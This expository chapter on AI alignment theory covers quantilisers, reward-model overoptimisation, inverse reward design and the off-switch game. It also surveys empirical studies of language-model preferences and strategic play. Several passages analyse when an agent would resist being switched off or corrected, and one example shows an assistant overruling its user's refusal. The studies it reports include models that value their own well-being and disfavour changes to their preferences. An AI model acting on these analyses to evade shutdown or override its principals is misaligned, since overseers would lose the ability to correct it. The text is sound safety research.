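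A quantiliser uses the proxy only to rank actions, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the errors. But its advantage disappears as q approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among the responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true utility of these responses returns to that of the base policy as the threshold rises, because large errors produce nearly all the highest scores.

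When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Light tails alone don't guarantee this, because errors that affect only mediocre responses can give those responses the highest scores, even if the errors average zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary text were roughly normally distributed, and the evidence from random text was consistent with light tails. They also searched for unusual text with very high scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rarer and larger errors could still exist.

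These results don't immediately explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance decline, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, because text that exploits a reward model may also have features people dislike. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can distort the objective. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

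### What optimising less leaves unsolved

A quantiliser's guarantee covers one choice. If the purchasing agent takes a 1% risk of disaster on each of 100 independent orders, the probability of at least one disaster is 63%. Quantilising a plan for all 100 orders at once doesn't solve the problem. If one in 10,000 of the buyers' orders is disastrous, about 1% of their 100-order plans contain a disastrous order, so the upper bound on the risk of disaster when choosing from the top 1% of plans is close to 100%.

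The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If one base action in 100 is disastrous, the guarantee gives no useful bound for a 1% quantiliser. A base distribution of random actions may be very safe but contain almost nothing worth doing. Human behaviour is a better base, but it rarely includes the unusual actions that someone might want a superhuman agent to take. If a good action has a base probability of one in a billion, a 1% quantiliser will choose it with a probability of at most one in ten million. Lowering q enough to make such actions likely also removes the protection.

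Competition gives owners a reason to lower q. Suppose supplier scores contain ordinary random errors, as in the first example of the previous section. A supplier chosen from the top 1% is then worth about 119 on average, and one chosen from the top 0.1% about 124. But if one base action in 10,000 is disastrous, the stricter selection also raises the upper limit on the risk of disaster from 1% to 10%. An owner who is losing customers to a rival may accept that risk, especially if most of the damage would fall on other people.

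## Treating the objective as unknown

Quantilisers and KL penalties limit how far an agent pursues a flawed objective, but the agent still treats that objective as the right one. It could instead treat the objective its principal wrote down as evidence of what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that machines would be safer with an appropriate amount of uncertainty about their objectives, because it would give them a reason to let people switch them off.

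Uncertainty about the objective changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent can learn something about the objective before it acts. If an agent thinks an order is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, and can never find out more, it behaves exactly like an agent that is sure the order is worth 1.2.

### Working backwards from a stated objective

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the agent considers which true utility functions could have led a designer to write the objective it received. The designer probably chose an objective that works well in the environment they had in mind, though they may have made a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class this with models of noisily rational choice, which use the same exponential rule as Ortega and Braun's:

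P(proxy | U) ∝ e^(β × V(proxy, U))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is how well an agent that maximised the proxy would do in the designer's environment, as measured by the true utility function U. A higher β means a more careful designer. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each U is, given the proxy.

Suppose the purchasing agent's owner writes "buy the cheapest parts" when they could have written "buy the cheapest genuine parts". Genuine parts are worth 100 to any owner. Counterfeits are cheaper, so they are worth 120 to an owner who doesn't mind them, but only 20 to one who does. The agent starts by giving each kind of owner a probability of 50%.

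If the owner had in mind a market without counterfeits, both instructions would have led to the same orders. The agent therefore learns nothing about counterfeits from the owner's choice of words, and the probability stays at 50%. When counterfeits later appear, the agent values them at 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 20 = 70 and buys genuine parts.

If the owner's market was already full of counterfeits, the same instruction is evidence that the owner doesn't mind them. With β = 0.05, an owner who minded counterfeits would have written "buy the cheapest parts" only 1.8% of the time, and one who didn't mind would have written it 73% of the time. The probability that the owner minds falls to about 2.4%, so the agent values counterfeits at about 118 and buys them.

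An agent of this kind relies on the stated objective in situations the designer considered and is more careful elsewhere. But it can only be uncertain about features that appear in its list of possible utility functions. If no function on the list depends on whether parts are genuine, the agent will buy counterfeits without hesitation.

### Assistance games

A principal can reveal much more about what they want by acting than by writing a single objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues had already built a model around this idea, called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. (Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour.) Researchers now often call such models *assistance games*.

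An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine. The human knows her own utility function but cannot write it down correctly, and the machine has only a prior over that function. Both act, and both receive the human's utility as their payoff.

| | What the agent has to go on | Who acts | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | A stated objective | The agent | The stated objective |
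| Inverse reward design | A stated objective and a prior over true utility | The designer writes, then the agent acts | True utility, as inferred from the stated objective |
| Assistance game | A prior over true utility and the human's actions | Both | True utility, as inferred from what the human does |

Since both players want the agent to learn, the human may act purely to teach it. For example, an owner might order genuine parts once in a market full of counterfeits so that the agent can see which ones she picks.

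### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. Suppose the purchasing agent has found the order described above, which is worth 10 or −12. The owner knows which, and being switched off is worth 0. The agent has three options:

- It can place the order at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the order and wait. A rational owner lets it go ahead if the order is good and switches it off if the order is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

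Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse on average by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain over the agent's next best option is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is what the agent would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected loss from bad orders if it simply acted. In the example they are 6 and 4.8, so Δ is 4.8, the difference between 6 and 1.2.

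An agent that is uncertain of its objective has a reason to let its owner switch it off, even if it places no special value on the off switch. It aims to do what is good for the owner, and the owner's decision is information about what that is. An agent that is certain of its objective has no use for this information, and being switched off would only stop it from achieving the objective. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

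The argument for waiting requires the owner's decision to depend on how good the order is. Suppose a power cut would stop a waiting agent 40% of the time, whatever the order was worth. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which is less than placing the order at once. The agent would therefore have a reason to protect itself against power cuts, but not against its owner.

### When the human makes mistakes

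Now let the owner err with probability *e*, either by stopping a good order or by approving a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 12 = 6 − 10.8e

This is higher than 1.2 only if *e* is below about 0.44, so the owner needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss for this agent to ask her. But the agent in the example is also very unsure about the order. If it were more confident, the owner would have to be more reliable for it to ask her.

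| Probability that the order is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect owner | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 9.978 | 9.99 | 0.12% |

The gain from asking also shrinks, from 4.8 in the first row to 0.012 in the last. The game has no penalty for asking. If a question took up 0.2 worth of the owner's time, the agent would stop asking somewhere between the second row and the third, even if the owner never made a mistake.

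Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the human approves an action worth U, and π′(U) the rate at which this probability rises with U. Then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the agent's best guess)

The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the human's interventions were random. The first term can outweigh it if the agent is uncertain enough and the human is more likely to approve better actions. With a perfectly rational human and a mean of 1.2, Δ is about 3.4 when σ is 10 but only 0.06 when σ is 1.

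Sometimes an agent should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

A designer might try to keep the agent deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the incentive to defer but made the agent less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, but such an agent becomes less uncertain as it learns, so it will defer less.

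The human's decision is also the only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it can from those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Five numbers are enough

The result for normal distributions depends on a convenient assumption about the agent's beliefs, and the paper's simulations also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) remove both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They model a human who sometimes errs as a rational player whose utility function is random. For example, an owner who errs 20% of the time acts just like a rational player who has the owner's utility function with probability 0.8 and its exact opposite with probability 0.2. Standard game theory, which assumes rational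 players, then applies.

They show that the agent's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability *p* that the action is good, its average value *u₊* if it is good and *u₋* if it is bad, and the probabilities *r₊* and *r₋* that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

p × r₊ × u₊ + (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × u₋

It is useful to separate the owner's mistakes about good orders from her mistakes about bad ones. An owner who approves everything errs only on bad orders, and deferring to her is worth 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, the same as not asking. If she is overcautious and stops every bad order and half the good ones, deferring is worth 3, so she is still worth asking.

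The agent still needs a source for the five numbers. If it underestimates how well its owner judges bad orders, it may go ahead when it should have asked.

### Can an owner count on being asked?

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may fail to defer to people because it doesn't value learning or isn't certain to learn what they actually prefer.

The off-switch result resembles a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If information is free, an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by learning before it acts. This guarantee does not extend to other decision rules, such as maximin expected utility, which judges each option by the least favourable of several priors.

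Suppose such an agent knows that the order is good with probability 0.6 but has no idea how reliable its owner is, so *e* could be anything from 0 to 1. If it acts without asking, it expects to gain 1.2. If it asks, the probability that the order is good could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the owner answers. The worst case from acting is then a loss of 12, so the agent does nothing and gets 0. It therefore prefers not to hear the answer.

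Neth argues that developers may have reason to build agents with such rules, because many people dislike risk and ambiguity and may want agents that share their attitude. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can also have a reason to refuse information if it thinks it might update incorrectly. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction, so a sophisticated agent should give some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth argues that for any such probability, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information, though this doesn't establish that these situations are common.

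His other objection applies even if the agent values learning. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so booking it without asking is worth 40. Asking a reliable Alice would be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Alice may mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

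Rob may still be willing to listen to Alice, but he won't always do what she says. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. There is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and because she might like it very much, booking it is worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob books it. An agent can therefore value information about people's preferences and still overrule them.

Some would say Rob is right to do this because Alice might be mistaken, and Neth agrees that it looks acceptable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify a correct objective, and specifying a correct prior over objectives may be just as hard. An agent with a strange prior could confidently ignore a sincere refusal. Russell's example of an irreversible mistake is a climate policy that permanently turns the sky orange.

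This objection seems to refute any claim that uncertain agents will *always* defer, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves shown that deference depends on how well people choose. It doesn't undermine their more modest result that uncertainty gives an agent some reason to accept correction. If an owner needs the agent to stop every time she tells it to, no matter how sure it is that she is wrong, she needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about her.

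### Telling goals from mistakes

An agent in an assistance game interprets its owner's actions by assuming that she is at least roughly rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong examine what happens if the agent must learn both how rational she is and what she wants.

One model divides a person into a reward function R, which contains her goals, and a *planner* p, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. The agent sees only the resulting policy, p(R). If its owner always orders from supplier A and never from supplier B, the agent sees those choices but not the goals, skills and biases behind them.

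| Her goal | Her planner | What she does | How the agent should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers A | Chooses what she likes best | Orders from A | Order from A |
| She prefers B | Chooses what she likes least | Orders from A | Order from B |
| She doesn't care | Orders from A whatever she wants | Orders from A | Either will do |

All three explanations fit perfectly. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume the agent already knows what she would do in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. They add that whatever the agent then does, it may be making a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

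Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. AIXI's prior does the same by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. But Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring simple explanations leads to the wrong ones here.

Any complete explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The third explanation in the table is only slightly longer, because it consists of that description plus a short instruction to behave this way regardless of the goal. A realistic explanation has to include more detail, such as how strong each bias is and when it applies. If the realistic explanation needs 1,000 bits beyond the description of the behaviour and the third needs 50, the realistic one starts with 2^950 times less weight.

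Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that realistic accounts are longer. They support this by noting that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person after a discussion. Such judgements therefore seem to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. As with AIXI, one could pick an odd programming language in which the realistic account is short.

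The problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the first two rows of the table, turns any explanation into its opposite and takes only a few extra bits. The agent therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether its owner wants something or wants to avoid it. In the off-switch game, an agent that believed the owner always chose what she liked least would take her refusal as evidence that she wanted it to go ahead.

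People still manage to interpret each other. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that an AI system would need such assumptions too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and computing power, as in the resource-rational analysis of anchoring. An agent that assumed this could recognise a failed plan as an attempt to reach a goal, and give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer.

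This would rule out the owner who deliberately chooses what she likes least, by assuming that people's behaviour aims at something good for them. Mindermann and Armstrong say that an agent can't learn this kind of assumption from observation. The assumption may still be reasonable, but the agent's conclusions will be wrong wherever people's mistakes have some other source.

### Changing the proxy along the way

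A principal can also avoid committing to a fixed objective by updating the proxy at intervals. If an incomplete proxy stays fixed, optimising it eventually reduces whatever it omits to a minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a principal who keeps updating the proxy to suit the current allocation of resources can benefit from the agent's work, even under adversarial assumptions about how the agent behaves.

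Their content recommender illustrates why. It starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a true utility of 16. Suppose the designers first tell it to maximise revenue plus diversity and leave the other two unchanged. Revenue and diversity both go to 5, and true utility rises to 18. The designers then do the same with engagement and well-being, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20, even though neither proxy included more than two of the four attributes.

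This works only if the agent leaves the unmentioned attributes alone, or the designers step in before it has changed them much. If the agent is free to use them, it drives both to 0, as it did with diversity and well-being under the original proxy. The designers must also know which attributes are currently worth more than the resources they use, including attributes that are hard to measure. This requires less knowledge than writing down the whole utility function, because they only have to compare small changes from the present state, but they still have to monitor everything they care about.

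The agent must also accept changes to its proxy objective. If it simply maximises its current proxy, it has a reason to prevent a new one from replacing it. It has much less reason to resist if it treats each proxy as evidence about the true objective, since a new proxy is more evidence.

### What contracts leave out

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem among people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and a court can't enforce terms that depend on things it can't verify. Even a contract for "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys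 the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Some contracts are incomplete on purpose, because the parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or to let a court fill the gap. Economists have also found that rewarding everything measurable can be a mistake. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car may need weaker rewards for speed if its designers can't reliably reward it for being considerate to other drivers.

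Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focus mostly on how people cope with gaps in contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom have supplied an implied term that she should avoid the vase. A robot rewarded for each box, with no access to such terms, knocks the vase over.

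Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve the problem. People won't mind a broken vase if the boxes contain equipment that a trauma patient urgently needs, but the patient may mind very much if they believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to predict how the community would judge an action in its context, and to count expected condemnation against it, much as people do when they anticipate guilt.

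For example, suppose the robot loses 2 points for walking around the vase and 50 for being condemned. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that people would condemn it for breaking the vase, the expected loss from breaking it is 45, so the robot takes the detour. If the boxes are urgent and the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is 1, so it goes straight ahead.

The robot is then learning a group's norms, which its owner may dislike, rather than the owner's own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need such outside norms, but they don't describe how to build a system that reads them reliably. Somebody also has to decide how heavily the robot should be penalized for condemnation, which is another guess about what people want.

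### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target even for an agent that serves one person. People's preferences change with context and over time. When a change comes from learning, an assistant could aim for what its user would want if better informed. But preferences also change for other reasons, as when someone takes up a new way of life, or gets used to bad conditions and stops wanting anything better. In these cases neither the earlier nor the later preferences are simply better informed, so the assistant can't decide which to serve from the user's preferences alone.

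They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its role, which for a general assistant are those of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, or that a preference in one context carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the user understand the choice and leaves the decision to them. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people on the user's behalf.

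A purchasing agent would have a narrower role with its own standards. A good buyer looks for low prices but doesn't deceive suppliers or knowingly buy counterfeits, even if the owner would profit. These standards might also forbid the two agents in the parts game from colluding, even though both owners would gain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much existing training already works this way, although developers describe it as learning human preferences. The people who compare a language model's responses usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless each one is, not which they would personally like to receive. Their choices are evidence about a standard, much as a stated objective is evidence about true utility in inverse reward design.

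The proposal makes some questions easier, since what a good buyer does about counterfeits is clearer than what an owner would want after full reflection. But to help its user, an assistant still has to learn what the user wants, so it has to distinguish the user's goals from their mistakes. The people who judge its responses also make mistakes. If training turns their judgements into a score that the assistant maximises, the score is a proxy for good assistance and can fail like any other proxy.

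It also leaves open who should set the standards. Most users might enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, while the copyright holders would object. If most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, an average of their judgements will permit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving some people a veto, or giving more weight to those a harm would affect most. They want the people concerned to agree on the norms for each role. Agreement may be hard to reach where people disagree about the role itself, such as whether an assistant should mainly carry out its user's wishes or look after the user's interests.

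## How language-model agents compare with these models

Developers train a language model first to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Nobody writes down a utility function for it, so researchers have to work out from its behaviour what it prefers, if anything, and how well it pursues that. By the time they publish, newer models have usually replaced the ones they tested.

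### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave a model two of these at a time and required it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

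Language models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so the fitted utilities are random. Each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the parrot has a mean of 1 and property rights a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time. No choice of means can reproduce circular preferences, so a good fit suggests that the preferences are consistent.

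The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

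The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap, so forced choices alone can't show whether larger models have fewer gaps. A better test would be to add a small bonus to one option, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album.

An agent's preferences can be consistent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues compared goods by fitting a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny these preferences if asked directly. The exchange rates are sensitive to errors in the fit. If two goods have the same a, one unit of the first is worth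 e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second, so overestimating b₁ − b₂ by 0.7a roughly doubles the rate.

GPT-4o also departed from the standard model in how it discounted the future. Given a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kn) for a delay of n months, much better than the exponential curve γⁿ. An agent with hyperbolic discounting can reverse its preferences as time passes. With k = 0.1, $1,100 in two months is worth about $917 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are 24 months further away, the $1,100 is worth about $306 today and the $1,000 about $294, so the agent plans to wait for the larger payment, but after those 24 months it will take the $1,000 instead.

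Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show the models would actively resist such a change. All 23 models date from February 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

### Changing the wording

Swapping the order of two options controls for only one effect of wording. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it picks each option 50% of the time across the two orders, which the method records as indifference.

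In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) cites two studies of how language models make decisions. Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities do not fit their subsequent decisions. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found that models' choices between risky options departed substantially from expected utility maximisation and depended heavily on the prompt.

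In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) gave models seven versions of the same role in a game with fixed payoffs. On average, these produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, and up to five in some scenarios. Some versions differed in more than wording, for example in how strongly they told the agent to prioritise payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad attribute the variation in outcomes to these changes rather than to chance. But the test they report compared models and found no significant difference between them, which doesn't rule out chance as the cause of the variation.

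These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles, because a model can rank outcomes consistently within each wording but differently across wordings. For example, the purchasing agent might prefer supplier A when a message mentions "the factory" and supplier B when it mentions "the company". Its preferences may contain no cycle under either wording, but a trader who can choose the wording could charge it €5 to switch from B to A and another €5 to switch back.

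### Taking the right number of steps

Games provide a stricter test because the payoffs are known and researchers can calculate the best response. Even then, an agent may make a wrong move because it misjudged its opponent, miscalculated its reply, or pursued something other than the payoff.

Zhang and Sarkar separated the first two in August 2026. They designed games in which each level of reasoning, up to about level ten, leads to a different action. In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 extra points, and one who requests exactly 1 less gets 8 extra. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

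When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, did so in 41% to 54% of trials, but its action was within one level of the right one in at least 91%.

In its written reasoning, Sonnet calculated each best response correctly but took one step too few when the target was above level 4. For example, a level-5 opponent requests 60, so the best reply is 58, which brings 82 points. A player who stops one step early also requests 60 and gets only 60 points. Above level 4, the prompts also named the opponent's level instead of describing its sophistication in words. Sonnet may have misread these labels, so the result doesn't clearly establish a limit on how deeply it can reason.

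In a second set of trials, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves, which included some random mistakes. When these mistakes were rarest, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the request game, 55% to 66% in a five-player version, 10% to 18% in an auction where losers also pay their bids, and under 3% in a game about dividing a sum. Models did better when their reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% in trials with such reasoning and 19% in the rest, but only 6% of its trials contained it.

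In some of the errors, the models responded badly to a correct belief. Against level-0 opponents, they often identified the opponent's action and then reasoned several steps too far. Another apparent failure may not have been a mistake. A level-9 opponent in the request game should request 52, so Zhang and Sarkar count 50 as the right reply, but the models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

However, such an opponent requests 52 at most about 76% of the time under the formula that generated the past moves. If it keeps playing this way, requesting 50 earns at most about 50 + 0.76 × 24 = 68 points on average, while requesting 70 always earns 70. The models' choice was therefore better than the one counted as correct, whether or not they had worked this out.

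### Learning to play an equilibrium

Kang proves that language models that play each other repeatedly will approach a Nash equilibrium without special training if they are "reasonably reasoning". This means that each agent updates its beliefs about its opponents by Bayes' rule, and that its play eventually becomes close to a best response to those beliefs in the situations that actually arise.

The second condition allows for randomness. Kang's agent draws one possible opponent strategy from its current beliefs and plays the best response to it, much as in Thompson sampling. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 1 − Σp² by relying on a single draw, where each p is the probability it gives to a possible strategy. This bound equals the probability that two independent draws would differ. The agent loses at most 0.18 if it gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, and at most 0.02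 if it gives them 99% and 1%.

The theorem for these agents has demanding assumptions. Each agent must start with a finite list of strategies that includes the one its opponent uses, which is a strong form of the grain of truth. The evidence must also eventually rule out any listed strategy that would call for a different response. Kang also excludes games such as matching pennies, the subject of Foster and Young's negative result.

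The experiments used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of the model played each game for at least 200 rounds, after which the game had a 75% chance of continuing each round. The first version of the agent chose an action directly, with its usual reasoning turned off. The second predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a response. The third used strategy sampling. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which the two copies' actions matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games.

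| | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Strategy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative equilibrium named in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same, with payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The test in the first row is lenient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as passes, so two players choosing at random would pass half the time.

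The second row is harder to interpret. Each agent was prompted to expect an opponent that cooperates but punishes defection for three rounds. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round, so even with a 75% chance of each further round, cooperating for four rounds is worth about 8.2 points on average. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points, then nothing during the punishment. An agent that believed the prompt and looked ahead would therefore cooperate. The agents that only predicted the next move had no reason to cooperate, and if both copies defect, each is playing its best response to the other.

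The third version succeeded partly because an outside program did the planning. The language model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and the program simulated possible replies and chose the one with the highest value. Because of the outside planning and the named target, the experiment is a good test of whether such a system can carry out a cooperative plan, but much weaker evidence that language models will find one by themselves.

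### Playing a role instead of the payoffs

An agent may also be able to find the best response and still not play it. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's experiments, a model played four roles in an environmental policy game: an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each role had two options, such as polluting or producing cleanly, and chose without seeing the others' choices. The environmentally friendly actions formed an equilibrium in 41 scenarios, and the polluting ones did in the other 12. In one of those 12, an embargo makes clean production impossible.

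When the prompts described each role's identity and motives, almost no run reached the polluting equilibrium, even when the agents could see every payoff. Without these descriptions, the results depended on the model.

| Model, without role descriptions | Polluting equilibrium, payoffs shown | Green equilibrium, payoffs hidden | Green equilibrium, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
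| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

The first column suggests that the larger Qwen model could find the polluting equilibrium, so when it failed to do so with a role description, it was probably acting on the role rather than miscalculating. Llama and Mistral did not reach this equilibrium under any condition, so the same inference doesn't hold for them. They may have been unable to work it out, or they may have avoided polluting regardless of the payoffs.

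The last column makes even the Qwen result less clear. If removing the roles simply made the model follow the payoffs, it should also have reached the green equilibrium when it could see them. Instead, its success rate fell from 96.1% to 16.6%. A run counts only if all four roles choose correctly, so individual choices may have been better than this rate suggests. If each role independently chose correctly 64% of the time, all four would do so in about 17% of runs. But the 90% in the first column may partly reflect a tendency to choose the polluting actions whenever the prompt contains a payoff table.

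A better test would combine this design with Zhang and Sarkar's by asking each agent what it expects the others to do and which action would then earn it the most. An agent that answers correctly but acts differently is pursuing something other than the stated payoff. Its designer may have wanted that. For example, if an owner tells the purchasing agent that it is an ethical buyer, refusing the cheapest supplier is a reasonable reading of the instruction.

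Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that people who use such simulations to study policy shouldn't treat the outcomes as neutral predictions, because the role description can determine them. This seems right for the models they tested, but those models are small and now old, and each game lasted only one round.

### Inconsistent errors or a wrong goal

An agent that fails at a long task may have consistently pursued the wrong goal, or its behaviour may have served no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They divided error into bias and variance, as in the earlier comparison of simple and flexible rules, but here the variance comes from running the same model repeatedly on the same task. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is

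variance / (bias² + variance)

with both parts summed over all the tasks.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. One that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so all its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. One that alternates between 10 and 14 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

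Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 runs of each. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder tasks usually take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers also compared runs of the *same* task. Runs with more reasoning or more actions than the median had higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, although the two groups had similar average scores. This doesn't prove that the extra length caused the inconsistency, because a model that happens to start badly may both reason for longer and give a more erratic answer.

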